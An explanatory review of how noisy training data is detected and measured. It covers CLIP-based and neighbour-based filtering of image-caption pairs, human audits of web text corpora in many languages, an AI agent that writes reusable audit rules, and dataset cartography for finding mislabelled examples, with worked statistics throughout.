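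Scientific figures have a similar problem. *S1-MMAlign* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives "Figure 3: Ablation study results" as a typical caption. It is correct, but only someone with the paper at hand can tell what the figure shows.

### The CLIP score

The standard filter for such pairs is based on CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and OpenAI trained it to match images with their captions. A pair's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between its image and text embeddings. LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million web pairs, contains only pairs that scored at least 0.3.

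The score measures how closely CLIP relates the caption to the image, not how well the caption describes it. CLIP can read words in a picture, so a banner that says "Summer sale" with the alt text "Summer sale" may score highly, although a model can learn little from the pair except how to read. As in sentence mining, fine detail is a weakness, because a caption that mentions two dogs in a photograph of three has nearly the same content as the correct caption and therefore a similar embedding. Rare subjects can score low because CLIP saw few examples of them in training. Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues (2025), in *LEMON*, warn that automatic filters may flag dialect phrases, under-represented languages and images of minority groups along with real errors.

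CLIP was also trained on web pairs, many of them misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tested how much CLIP's training data affects its ability to detect mismatches, using chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports. They gave 40% of the X-rays the report of another patient with the same disease label, then used three versions of CLIP to find the wrong pairs. A version trained on general biomedical images reached an AUC of 64.1%. Training on the X-ray collection itself raised this to 76.5%, even with the errors included, and training on the clean collection raised it to 88.4%.

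### Comparing a pair with its neighbours

LEMON, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, adds two checks to the CLIP score. Suppose a photograph of a train has the caption "This is a plane from the front view". The most similar photographs in the dataset will have captions about trains, and the most similar captions will belong to photographs of planes. Both facts suggest an error. The suspicion score is:

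s(x, y) = d(x, y) + β sₙ(x, y) + γ sₘ(x, y)

Here x is the image, y is the caption, and d is the distance between two embeddings, usually 1 minus their cosine similarity. The term sₙ uses the k examples (xⱼ, yⱼ) whose images are closest to x:

sₙ(x, y) = (1/k) Σⱼ d(y, yⱼ) · exp(−τ₁ d(x, xⱼ)) · exp(−τ₂ d(xⱼ, yⱼ))

The first factor is the distance between the caption and the neighbour's caption. The second gives less weight to neighbours whose images are less similar to x, and the third gives less weight to neighbours that look misaligned themselves. The term sₘ is computed the same way in reverse, by finding the closest captions and comparing their images with x.

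As an example with the default settings (k = 30, β = γ = 5, τ₁ = 0.1, τ₂ = 5), suppose the train photograph is 0.78 from the plane caption and 0.70 from a correct one. If each neighbour is 0.2 from the photograph and has an image–caption distance of 0.7, its weight is about 0.03. If the neighbours' captions are 0.5 from the plane caption and 0.2 from the correct one, sₙ, once multiplied by β, adds about 0.07 to the plane caption's score and 0.03 to the correct one's. If sₘ adds the same amounts, the totals are 0.93 and 0.76. The gap between the two scores roughly doubles, from 0.08 to 0.17.

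Zhang and colleagues tested LEMON on eight datasets. Four have class labels with real errors, either made by people or from the web. The other four pair images with text: two sets of everyday photographs (Flickr30k and MS COCO), film posters with plot summaries (MM-IMDb), and the chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR). In these four, the researchers replaced the text of 40% of the examples with text from other examples. The table shows the AUC in per cent for LEMON and some of the methods it was compared with.

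| Method | Flickr30k | MS COCO | MM-IMDb | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEMON, tuned | 94.5 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 70.4 |
| LEMON, default settings | 93.6 | 92.0 | 84.3 | 66.3 |
| CLIP score alone | 94.8 | 93.8 | 85.1 | 64.1 |
| CapFilt | 98.6 | 99.3 | 82.7 | 49.7 |
| VDC | 92.9 | 94.1 | 80.5 | 50.8 |
| LLaVA | 79.3 | 80.3 | 58.4 | 53.9 |
| Confident learning | 63.1 | 71.5 | 52.8 | 61.8 |
| Data maps | 52.7 | 68.9 | 54.0 | 50.2 |

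LEMON's gain over the CLIP score is small except on X-rays, and it depends on tuning. With default settings, LEMON did worse than the CLIP score on three of the four datasets. Tuning requires 100 to 500 examples that someone has already checked. Data maps and confident learning, designed for class labels, did poorly on captions. On the class-label datasets, data maps and a related method, area under the margin, roughly matched LEMON or beat it on two of the four, but they require training a classifier.

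The researchers also ran LEMON on Flickr30k and MS COCO without planting any errors, and checked by hand the 200 pairs it ranked most suspicious in each. In Flickr30k, 41% of these were misaligned, compared with 32.5% of the 200 ranked most suspicious by CLIP score. In MS COCO, the figures were 25.5% and 19.5%. Deleting all the flagged pairs would therefore have removed more good pairs than bad ones.

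### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and produces text, so a developer can ask it whether a caption fits an image. Three of the methods in the table use such models. The researchers prompted LLaVA, a general model, directly. VDC prompts a model with questions about the image and checks the answers against the caption. CapFilt is a filter trained on clean MS COCO captions. It was nearly perfect on everyday photographs but no better than chance on X-rays. These models are several generations old and current ones would probably do better, but a good result on one kind of image does not guarantee a good result on another.

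Large models are expensive to run over millions of pairs, so Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025), in *Trust the Model*, trained a small model to imitate a large one. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 5,000 pairs from 1 to 10 and explained each score. After people reviewed the results, the team trained a two-billion-parameter model on them. This model then scored 20,000 web pairs, and the team kept the roughly 3,500 that got at least 9. This filtering raised the average CLIP score from 0.298 to 0.313.

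As a further test, they trained one captioning model on the filtered pairs and another on all of them. Gemini compared the two models' captions for 500 images and chose those of the model trained on filtered pairs in 59.4% of cases. Since Gemini had also supplied the scores for training the filter, this result may partly measure how well the filter had learned Gemini's preferences.

The small judge also gives a rough mismatch rate for CC12M, a public set of 12 million image-text pairs from the web. Of 4,994 sampled pairs, 577 (about 12%) scored 3 or less. The score reflects the caption's quality as well as its fit with the image, so the share of misaligned pairs could be lower. The average CLIP score was 0.27 for these low-scoring pairs and 0.32 for pairs that scored 9 or 10. Because these averages are so close, a CLIP threshold is likely to keep many pairs that the judge scores low.

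Hand checks of LEMON's output give a minimum rate of misaligned pairs for the smaller datasets with human-written captions. Zhang and colleagues found at least 82 misaligned examples among the 2,014 they searched in Flickr30k (about 4%) and at least 51 among 10,000 in MS COCO (0.5%).

A mismatch rate measured on a larger web dataset may not stay accurate. DataComp and LAION contain image addresses instead of the images, and Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) point out in *GPIC* that links in such lists go dead. An address can also start returning a different picture while the stored caption stays the same, creating a new misaligned pair. The lists themselves also change. LAION withdrew its largest set, LAION-5B, in December 2023 after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in it. In August 2024 it released a version without the known links, but this clean-up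 did not address mismatched captions.

### Replacing the captions

Developers can have a model write new captions instead of filtering out bad ones. Chandrasegaran and colleagues did this for GPIC, a set of about 100 million images from Flickr and Wikimedia. They used Qwen3-VL-4B, an open vision-language model, and the captioning took about 1,500 hours on a single high-end chip. They published the images themselves, not just their web addresses, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, so the set doesn't shrink when links go dead.

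Generated captions rarely belong to a different picture, but they get details wrong. To choose a model, Chandrasegaran and colleagues had people correct draft captions for 1,520 images, then had a language model grade new captions against the corrected ones on a scale from 0 to 2. Qwen3-VL-4B scored 1.68 for its overall summary, 1.60 for where things are in the image, and 1.55 for matching properties such as colours to the right objects. The mistakes may also be less varied than those in alt text, which thousands of web developers write, because a single model that tends to miscount birds will do so throughout the dataset.

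Wang and colleagues used a model to rewrite the captions of 15.5 million scientific figures. They gave it each paper's title and abstract, along with the passage that discusses the figure, and the average caption grew from 267 to 759 characters. The extra context can explain what a figure is for, but it also lets the model repeat a claim from the abstract that the figure does not show. The new captions were more fluent and matched the figures better by CLIP score, but neither measure is likely to catch a well-written caption that describes a falling curve as rising.

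## What have audits of web text found?

Developers of web datasets mostly judged their data by how well models trained on it performed. In 2021, two teams examined the text itself, one in a large English dataset and the other in samples from more than 200 small and large corpora in many languages.

### An English dataset and the pages its filters removed

C4 holds 365 million documents from a single snapshot of Common Crawl, taken in April 2019. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) traced the documents to their websites. The largest source was patents.google.com, where Google publishes machine translations of foreign patents. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English. Some of these offices also accept translations, so the machine-translated share may be lower.

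C4 also contained text from tests used to evaluate models, which can inflate the scores of models trained on C4. For one summarisation test, about 25% of the reference summaries appeared in C4 word for word, apart from capitals and punctuation.

The makers of C4 deleted every document containing a word from a blocklist, to remove obscene and hateful text. Dodge and colleagues compared versions of the dataset with and without this step, which removed about 30 million documents (8%). They grouped a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, and only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The blocklist removed 42% of the documents that a statistical model classed as African American English, compared with 6.2% of those it classed as White-aligned English. The model was trained on tweets, so its labels for web pages are approximate, but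 such errors are unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. Reading a sample of the finished dataset could not have revealed these differences, because it doesn't include the removed documents.

### Five multilingual datasets

English is the language that web pipelines handle best. Kreutzer and colleagues concentrated on languages with much less text. They chose three datasets of sentence pairs (CCAligned, WikiMatrix and ParaCrawl, which covers mainly European languages) and two of single-language text (OSCAR and mC4). They recruited 51 volunteers from language-technology research, who between them knew about 70 languages well. For each of 205 corpora, meaning one language or language pair in one dataset, a volunteer read 100 random lines, or the whole corpus if it was shorter. In total they read about 21,000 lines and gave each one a code:

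| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| CC | Correct, natural text |
| CS | Correct, but only a word or short phrase |
| CB | Correct, but boilerplate, such as "Reference number: 13634" |
| X | Both sentences are in the right language but do not match |
| WL | Wrong language |
| NL | Not language |

The first three codes count as correct. In OSCAR's Minangkabau corpus, for example, 64% of all lines were correct, but 58% were boilerplate and only 6% were natural sentences. The instructions were lenient because the aim was to find an upper limit on quality, so a translation passed if it conveyed most of the meaning.

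| Dataset | Corpora audited | Correct, macro-average | Correct, micro-average | Corpora under half correct | Corpora with nothing correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 24% | 51% | 19 | 1 |
| CCAligned | 65 | 29% | 54% | 44 | 7 |
| mC4 | 48 | 72% | 93% | 9 | 0 |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76% | 83% | 4 | 0 |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87% | 99% | 11 | 7 |

In all, 87 of the 205 samples were less than half correct, and 15 had no correct line.

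The main faults differed between datasets. In WikiMatrix, 68% of the pairs were misaligned, mostly because sentence mining had matched sentences with the same form but different facts. One English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and its supposed Dutch translation names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. A translation system trained on such pairs may learn to change names and dates while producing fluent text. In CCAligned, 31% of the lines were not language and another 29% were misaligned. The main problem in mC4 was text in the wrong language, at 16%. Much of the text labeled Shona was Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. Kreutzer and colleagues attribute many such errors to languages that the language identifier did not cover.

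Nine of the 15 corpora with nothing correct had fewer than 100 lines, and two of those had only one. The volunteers had read all nine in full, and few developers would have tried to use them. The other six were large enough that a developer might have mistaken them for usable data. The largest, CCAligned's Arabic in Latin letters, had 5,584,724 pairs. In the sample, 96% of its lines were not language and the rest were in the wrong language.

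Language codes were another source of error. In JW300, a collection of text from the website of Jehovah's Witnesses, 48 of the 417 codes were for sign languages, but the text under them was in spoken languages. The "Zambian Sign Language" corpus paired English sentences with copies of themselves. The original web pages probably had videos with a sign-language interpreter.

### Why the two averages differ

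Unlike a macro-average, a micro-average weights each language by its number of sentences. Italian and Ukrainian make up 69% of the pairs in the WikiMatrix corpora that the volunteers audited, so their samples, which were 42% and 87% correct, largely determine the micro-average of 51%. Tajik, whose sample had no correct pairs, makes up less than half a percent of the pairs. A micro-average over ten million pairs can depend on very few judgements. Without the 100 Ukrainian lines, this one would be about 39%.

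The published macro-averages do not quite weight languages equally. They probably count every audited line equally, so a one-line corpus hardly affects them. Seven of OSCAR's 51 samples had no correct lines, so an equal-weight average could not exceed 86%, but the published figure is 87%. Recalculating the average from the individual samples gives at most 77%. For CCAligned, the same calculation gives 33% instead of the published 29%.

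The difference between the averages helps explain why nobody had reported most of these faults. A random sentence from mC4 has a 63% chance of being in one of eight large European languages, where the text is mostly fine, so someone who browsed the whole dataset would have seen little wrong. The developers' tests had the same bias. OSCAR's makers, for instance, tested it by training models in Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, Finnish and Indonesian. Kreutzer and colleagues also suspect that researchers who got poor results from these datasets did not publish them.

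Larger corpora tended to have a higher share of correct lines. The rank correlation between size and that share ranged from 0.37 in OSCAR to 0.66 in mC4, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. But a large corpus could still be poor, as in CCAligned, which has 6.6 million pairs for Tagalog but only 13% correct in the sample.

### What a hundred lines can prove

Suppose a share p of a corpus is correct. The chance that 100 random lines include no correct one is:

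P(none correct) = (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

If p were 4%, this would happen less than 2% of the time. A sample with nothing correct therefore puts the true share below about 4% (3.6% at the usual 95% confidence level). For shares that are not close to 0 or 1, a good approximation to the 95% interval is:

observed share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / n)

If 50 of 100 sampled lines are correct, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 100), or about 10 percentage points, so the true share of correct lines is probably between 40% and 60%. Halving the margin takes four times as many lines.

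The size of the corpus hardly affects this calculation, so a sample of a hundred lines is about as informative for five million pairs as for fifty thousand. However, a small share of a large corpus can still be a lot of text. If 3.6% of the pairs in CCAligned's romanised Arabic were correct, that would be about 200,000 pairs.

A sample of 100 is enough to distinguish a corpus that is nearly all junk from one that is mostly sound, but it cannot measure quality precisely. Of the 44 CCAligned samples that scored below 50%, ten scored above 40%, and another twelve samples scored between 50% and 60%. The true value for any of these 22 could be on the other side of 50%. Of the 205 intervals at 95% confidence, about ten should miss the true value by chance.

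Reading more lines would not make the averages representative of the whole datasets, because Kreutzer and colleagues did not choose the languages at random. They took at least the ten smallest in each dataset, then languages for which they had speakers. The averages are also a poor basis for ranking the datasets, since each covers a different set of languages. ParaCrawl's 76% may be largely due to its concentration on European languages.

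### How well people judge languages they do not know

When no speaker of a language was available, volunteers relied on indirect evidence. They searched the web for a sentence, which often led to the original page and a clue to its language. In paired data, they compared the numbers in each sentence with those in its translation. Mistranslated words tended to recur, so volunteers could recognize ones they had already identified.

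To test this, Kreutzer and colleagues had non-speakers repeat some of the speakers' work. On CCAligned, the non-speakers chose the same code as the speakers, out of six, 66% of the time. Agreement rose to 79% when the only question was whether a line was correct. On OSCAR, agreement was 98% even with all the codes, presumably because OSCAR has no translations to judge.

These figures are less impressive for corpora that are nearly all junk. Only 6% of the Bambara sample was correct, so a person who marked every line as wrong would have agreed with the speaker 94% of the time. The non-speaker agreed 96% of the time. For Javanese, marking every line as wrong would have given 95% agreement, and the non-speaker's agreement was 92%. In Turkish, where 45% of the sample was correct, agreement was only 64%. Non-speakers can evidently recognise a worthless corpus, but their estimate for one of middling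 quality may be quite inaccurate.

### Filtering the data afterwards

Because so many lines were in the wrong language or not language at all, Kreutzer and colleagues tested whether running another language identifier on CCAligned could filter them out. They checked the results against the volunteers' codes. CLD3, the identifier used for mC4, had an average precision of only 40.6%.

A larger neural identifier did better. In corpora that were less than half correct, it raised median precision from 13.8% to 43.9%, but it also removed most of the correct text, reducing recall by 77.5%. Lingala was among the best cases, with precision rising from 8% to 80%. Filtering still removed half of the correct Lingala sentences and shrank the corpus from about 22,000 sentences to 3,000.

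The main fault in WikiMatrix was misaligned pairs whose two sides were in the right languages, which no language filter can remove. Where filtering fails, Kreutzer and colleagues suggest publishing known faults alongside the data. They also suggest not releasing corpora that contain almost no text in the stated language.

### Do the audit results predict how well models work?

M2M-124 is a translation model for 124 languages, trained on WikiMatrix, CCAligned and similar data. Kreutzer and colleagues compared the quality of its translations into English with the audit results for 21 languages. Translation quality had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the share of correct sentences and 0.66 with the size of the corpus. The product of the two, which estimates the number of correct sentences, had the highest correlation, 0.73.

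The order makes sense, because a model needs text that is both plentiful and correct. But with 21 languages, the true value of the 0.44 correlation could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.7, and the difference between 0.66 and 0.73 could be chance. For translation out of English, the correlation with the share of correct lines was 0.32, too weak to rule out chance.

*Do Language Models Care About Text Quality?* (2024) reports the opposite result. Professional linguists rated four web datasets in eleven European languages and scored OSCAR and MaCoCu above mC4 and CC100. The researchers then trained language models in five of the languages. The models trained on CC100 did best, even when all the datasets were cut to the same size. The two findings may be compatible, because Kreutzer and colleagues compared corpora that ranged from worthless to nearly perfect, and differences among usable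 datasets may matter much less.

An audit's results also depend on what the annotators are asked. For *Does Corpus Quality Really Matter for Low-Resource Languages?* (2022), native Basque speakers judged whether whole documents were high quality, rather than whether a line was in the right language. They rated under a third of the documents in mC4 and CC100 as high quality, compared with about two-thirds in a collection crawled from selected Basque sites.

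### Newer datasets

Larger datasets have since appeared, with better language identification and deduplication. HPLT 3.0, released in 2025, holds about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. Speakers of 23 languages read between 50 and 1,000 random documents each (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025, *HPLT 3.0*). In 21 of these languages, at most 12% of the documents were in the wrong language, and usually far fewer. In Asturian, 19–31% of the documents were in another language, often Spanish, and in Bosnian, 66–75% were in another language, mostly Serbian.

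The ranges are 95% intervals, which account only for sampling error. For Czech, the interval for unnatural text, such as word lists written for search engines, is 24–30%. Yet one Czech annotator marked 34% of the text as unnatural and another marked 1%. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not show which annotator was right.

Lombard, a language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland with about 3.5 million speakers, was not among the 23. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026) audited Lombard text in HPLT 3.0 and other datasets in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, named after a Lombard saying they compare to "garbage in, garbage out". One native speaker coded 100 examples from each corpus using Kreutzer and colleagues' scheme. This time boilerplate did not count as usable. The intervals in the table follow from the sample size.

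| Corpus | Size | Usable | 95% interval | Boilerplate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB (with English) | 8,725,803 | 1% | 0–5% | 0% |
| WikiMatrix (with English) | 10,435 | 25% | 17–35% | 6% |
| CulturaX | 4,793 | 7% | 3–14% | 93% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 1,608,399 | 12% | 6–20% | 1% |
| Glot500 | 342,156 | 45% | 35–55% | 23% |
| OLDI Seed (with English) | 6,193 | 99% | 95–100% | 1% |

The first five corpora come from the web, and people translated the last one by hand. NLLB appears to have over a thousand times as many pairs as OLDI Seed. Its usable share could amount to anywhere from about 2,000 to 475,000 good pairs, which would be hard to find among the rest. Much of the noise in HPLT 3.0 was text in neighbouring languages such as Romansh, Ladin and Piedmontese, the same kind of confusion Kreutzer and colleagues had reported.

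The CulturaX sample had no wrong text, but almost all of it was short Wikipedia entries about towns or stations that a bot had generated from a template. Under the earlier rule, which counted boilerplate as correct, CulturaX would have scored 100%.

Two audits of the same dataset can also disagree. Kreutzer and colleagues found that 13% of WikiMatrix's Lombard–English pairs were correct, including boilerplate. The 2026 audit found a comparable figure of 31%, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The later file had only about a quarter as many pairs, so someone may have removed the weaker ones. The audits also used different annotators, one per sample.

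Signoroni and Rychlý also checked which spelling systems the Lombard text used. Excluding the CulturaX templates, Eastern spellings made up at most 17% of the valid text in any corpus. A model trained on even the cleanest of these corpora would learn mainly Western Lombard.

### Text written by machines

Kreutzer and colleagues had no code for text that was in the right language but not written by a person. They acknowledged this gap, and later audits have tried to fill it. In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) examined all of mC4's Yiddish pages. They looked for websites that publish automatic translations in many languages, ran a second language identifier over the corpus, and checked hundreds of sites by hand. Only 42.2% of the pages came from known Yiddish sources. Hebrew, which uses the same script, made up 21.9%, and at least 29.8% seemed to be machine translations,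 most of which would probably have passed a check of the language alone.

Wikipedia has a similar problem, although developers often use it as a model of good text. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) ran automatic filters over every edition except English and removed 29.36% of the articles, almost all because they were near copies of other articles. The Cebuano edition, one of the largest with 6.1 million articles, lost 80%, mainly because bots had written most of it. The Yoruba edition lost almost 60% to exact copies, many of which contained only the word for "reference". The group that lost least included 113 editions in languages with very few resources, perhaps because they have committed moderators. The share removed measures quality only indirectly, since a filter for copies cannot detect a unique article full of mistakes.

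### An agent that writes tests

A manual audit describes one version of a dataset, so someone has to repeat it for each new version. Šuppa and colleagues tried to make audits reusable. They gave an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools, access to the 26.5 million documents in the Slovak part of FineWeb2. The agent could read at most 300 documents, but running statistics on the whole corpus did not count toward that limit. Its instructions did not mention any particular fault. For each problem it found, it had to write a rule that a program could use to select the affected documents in any later version.

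Three runs produced seven different rules, which covered four problems: a machine-generated content farm, pornographic spam, Czech or mixed Czech and Slovak text, and machine-translated health articles. The content farm was the largest, with 1,408,437 documents, or 5.32% of the corpus. Its pages were on subdomains of a free Google hosting service and combined scraps of text about money, jobs and other subjects. All three runs found the content farm, and the rule for it selects every page on that service's two domains.

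A native speaker then judged documents selected by each rule, mixed with random ones, without knowing which group each came from. A document counted as defective if it was not mainly Slovak or was unusable. The researchers accepted a rule if at least half of its judged documents were defective. Six of the seven rules passed, with defect rates from 53% to 100%. Of the 25 random documents, 2 (8%) were defective.

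The samples were small, so the defect rates are uncertain. The 53% rate for one rule comes from 9 defective documents out of 17, and the true rate could be anywhere from 31% to 74%. For the content farm, 14 of 19 documents were defective, with an interval of 51% to 88%. The 5.32% is therefore the share of documents on those domains, and between about 700,000 and 1.2 million of them are probably defective.

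The rule that failed was the one that selected the health articles. Only 1 of the 14 documents judged for that rule was defective, because the Slovak was fluent and the guidelines accepted decent translations. Katz and colleagues would probably have counted the same pages as faulty.

Each run cost between $2.21 and $2.84. Applying all seven rules to the whole corpus took 0.7 seconds, because the rules use only information stored during earlier processing, such as web addresses and counts of swear words. Having the model classify every document would have cost between $12,000 and $90,000.

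However, the agent did not find more than a simpler method did. The researchers showed the same model 300 documents at once, chosen by a fixed criterion, and asked it to propose rules. Given the 300 documents with the lowest language scores, it produced four rules that passed validation, for $1.03, while the agent's three runs produced two, three and three. A random sample was enough to find the content farm, since 300 random documents should include about 16 of its pages. Only the agent's runs produced validated rules for the pornographic spam, but sorting the corpus by its existing count of swear words would have revealed it.

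The agent added an exact count for each rule and a description of the problem. The researchers had to run the counts themselves for the simpler method's rules, though this takes only seconds once a rule exists.

The rules can also show how a fault changes over time. The content farm was almost absent before 2022, made up 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in early 2023, and had fallen to 0.39% in the newest crawl. Šuppa and colleagues turned each rule into a test that fails if the share of a future release matching the rule exceeds 1.2 times the current level. The tests can only detect kinds of spam that someone has already described, and nobody knows what share of the corpus's faults the seven rules catch.

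## How does dataset cartography work?

An audit of a sample gives a noise rate but misses most of the faulty examples, because they are outside the sample. Dataset cartography scores every labelled example in a training set, using the predictions a classifier makes while it trains. The scores therefore take little computation beyond the training run itself. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Dataset Cartography*, mainly to find the examples that help a model most, and also tested whether it could detect wrong labels.

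### Drawing the map

To make a data map, developers train a classifier on the whole dataset, shuffling the examples before each epoch. At the end of every epoch they store the probability that the model gives to each example's recorded label. After E epochs they compute three statistics for each example i:

confidence: μᵢ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

variability: σᵢ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ(yᵢ | xᵢ) − μᵢ)²]

correctness: cᵢ = (number of epochs in which yᵢ is the model's most probable label) / E

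Here xᵢ is the input, yᵢ is the recorded label and pₑ is the model's probability after epoch e. Confidence refers to the recorded label even if that label is wrong, so it is low when the model assigns a high probability to a different label.

The table works through three examples over five epochs. With only two possible labels, the model is correct whenever the probability is above 0.5.

| Example | Probability of the recorded label, epochs 1–5 | Confidence | Variability | Correctness |
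|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70, 0.85, 0.92, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 5/5 |
| B | 0.30, 0.75, 0.35, 0.80, 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 3/5 |
| C | 0.05, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0/5 |

For B, the differences from the mean are −0.25, 0.20, −0.20, 0.25 and 0. Their squares add up to 0.205, a fifth of that is 0.041, and the square root is 0.20.

The map has variability on the horizontal axis and confidence on the vertical axis. Example A is at the top left, in the easy-to-learn region. B is on the right, among the ambiguous examples, because the model's predictions for it kept changing. C is at the bottom left, in the hard-to-learn region, because the model consistently gives its recorded label a low probability. C may be mislabeled or atypical.

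The points on a typical map form an arch that bulges to the right, partly because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. An example with confidence μ therefore cannot have a variability above √(μ(1 − μ)). This limit is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5 but only 0.22 at 0.05 or 0.95, so the right-hand corners of the map are empty.

The regions have no natural borders. Swayamdipta and colleagues ranked the examples by one statistic at a time and took the top or bottom third. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data filtering methods for training language models*, used medians on three Russian text datasets and labeled examples ambiguous if their variability was above the median. Under that rule, about half of any dataset is ambiguous, however clean it is. To choose examples for deletion, they cut where the curve of sorted confidence values bent most sharply, which removed between 9% and 14% of each dataset.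 This cutoff depends on the shape of the curve, so these percentages are not estimates of the noise rate. Deleting the examples did not improve the classifier on any of the three datasets, although it did less harm than deleting the same number at random.

### Training on one region at a time

Swayamdipta and colleagues mapped four English datasets by fine-tuning (further training) a language model, RoBERTa-large, as a classifier on each. WinoGrande has about 40,000 sentences, each with a gap and two possible words to fill it. SNLI (about 549,000 sentence pairs) and MultiNLI (393,000) use the same task as *VariErr NLI*, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. In QNLI (105,000), the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In all four maps, the easy-to-learn region contained by far the most examples.

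They then trained models from scratch on a third of each dataset. The ambiguous third contained the examples with the highest variability and the hard-to-learn third those with the lowest confidence, so the two could overlap. They tested each model on examples from the same source as its training data and on tests that other researchers had built separately. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

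| Test | All data | Random third | Hard-to-learn third | Ambiguous third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, own validation set | 79.7 | 73.3 | 77.9 | 78.7 |
| WinoGrande, outside test | 86.0 | 85.6 | 87.2 | 87.6 |
| SNLI, own test set | 92.0 | 91.3 | 91.8 | 92.2 |
| SNLI, outside test | 61.8 | 60.4 | 62.0 | 63.5 |
| MultiNLI, own validation set | 90.2 | 89.8 | 89.5 | 90.1 |
| MultiNLI, outside test | 65.0 | 64.6 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
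| QNLI, own validation set | 93.7 | 92.7 | 93.3 | 93.8 |
| QNLI, outside test | 81.7 | 78.3 | 83.3 | 83.9 |

The model trained on the ambiguous third scored higher than the one trained on all the data on every outside test. On the datasets' own tests, the two models scored about the same, except on WinoGrande, where the model trained on the ambiguous third scored one point lower. Training on the third of WinoGrande with the highest confidence gave worse results than training on a random third, with scores of 69.4% on WinoGrande's own validation set and 83.9% on the outside test. The validation set is harder because WinoGrande's makers had filtered out the easier questions.

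Some of these gains are small for the size of the test. The outside test for WinoGrande has 424 questions, so the gain from 86.0% to 87.6% is about seven questions and could easily be chance. The gain on QNLI, about 117 questions out of 5,324, is much harder to attribute to chance. The figures for SNLI and MultiNLI are the best of three training runs, while the others are averages of three.

The method does not save computing time at first, because finding the ambiguous third of the data requires training a model on all of it.

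Training only on ambiguous examples failed when there were too few of them. Models trained on at least the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande did well, but those trained on 17% or less did no better than guessing, even after several restarts. Random subsets worked even at 5%. Swayamdipta and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the most ambiguous 17%, or about 700 examples, with easy-to-learn ones. Training succeeded, and the model beat one trained on a random 17% on WinoGrande's own validation set, but did no better than it on the outside test. Replacing too many examples lowered the scores again.

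The ranking of the regions does not hold for every dataset. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) repeated the selection on SST-5, a set of film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment, also using RoBERTa-large. Training on all the data gave 58.1% accuracy, and training on a random third gave 54.2%. The third with the highest correctness did best, at 59.3%, while the lowest-confidence and lowest-correctness thirds each gave less than 34%. Neighbouring grades of sentiment are easy to confuse, so the hard examples in SST-5 may include many with doubtful labels. In WinoGrande, whose makers had checked the answers carefully, the lowest-confidence third probably consisted mostly of difficult but correctly labelled sentences.

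### Using confidence to find wrong labels

Some of the hard-to-learn examples are clearly mislabeled. One WinoGrande sentence contrasts Amy's meticulous handwriting with Cynthia's sloppy handwriting, but Amy is labeled as the careless one. In an SNLI example, a description of people walking down a street is labeled as contradicting the statement that they are outside.

To test whether confidence can find such errors, Swayamdipta and colleagues switched the answers of 1% of WinoGrande's examples, about 400, and retrained the model. They chose these examples from the easy-to-learn region to avoid accidentally correcting an answer that was already wrong. The switched examples moved to the low-confidence part of the map, and some also became more variable.

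The researchers then trained a simple classifier to separate switched examples from untouched ones, with confidence as its only input. It made no mistakes on a test set with equal numbers of each. A classifier that used only variability had an F1 score of 70%.

The researchers then applied the confidence classifier to the original datasets, which had no planted errors. To check the results, two of them relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples from each dataset without seeing the recorded labels or the classifier's output. The two agreed on 96% of the examples after discussion.

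| | WinoGrande | SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, approximately | 40,000 | 500,000 |
| Flagged as wrong | 31 | 15,000 |
| Flagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous | 67% | 76% |
| Unflagged examples that were wrong or ambiguous | 13% | 4% |

Swayamdipta and colleagues report drawing 50 flagged examples from each dataset, but WinoGrande had only 31. The 67% figure for WinoGrande must therefore come from a smaller sample or from a selection that they do not describe.

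The percentages show that the flags were informative, since a flagged example was much more likely to be faulty than an unflagged one. The paper does not give the classifier's recall, but these figures imply it:

WinoGrande: 0.67 × 31 ≈ 21 faulty examples flagged; 0.13 × 39,969 ≈ 5,200 missed; recall ≈ 0.4%

SNLI: 0.76 × 15,000 = 11,400 flagged; 0.04 × 485,000 = 19,400 missed; recall ≈ 37%

The numbers of missed examples are uncertain because each is estimated from a sample of about 50. For WinoGrande, the 95% interval for the 13% runs from about 6% to 25%. Even at 6%, the classifier would have missed about 2,400 faulty examples, and its recall would be below 1%. For SNLI, the 4% represents about two examples. Its interval runs from about 1% to 14%, so recall could be from about 15% to 70%. These calculations count ambiguous examples as faulty, as the researchers did, and recall for label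 errors alone may differ.

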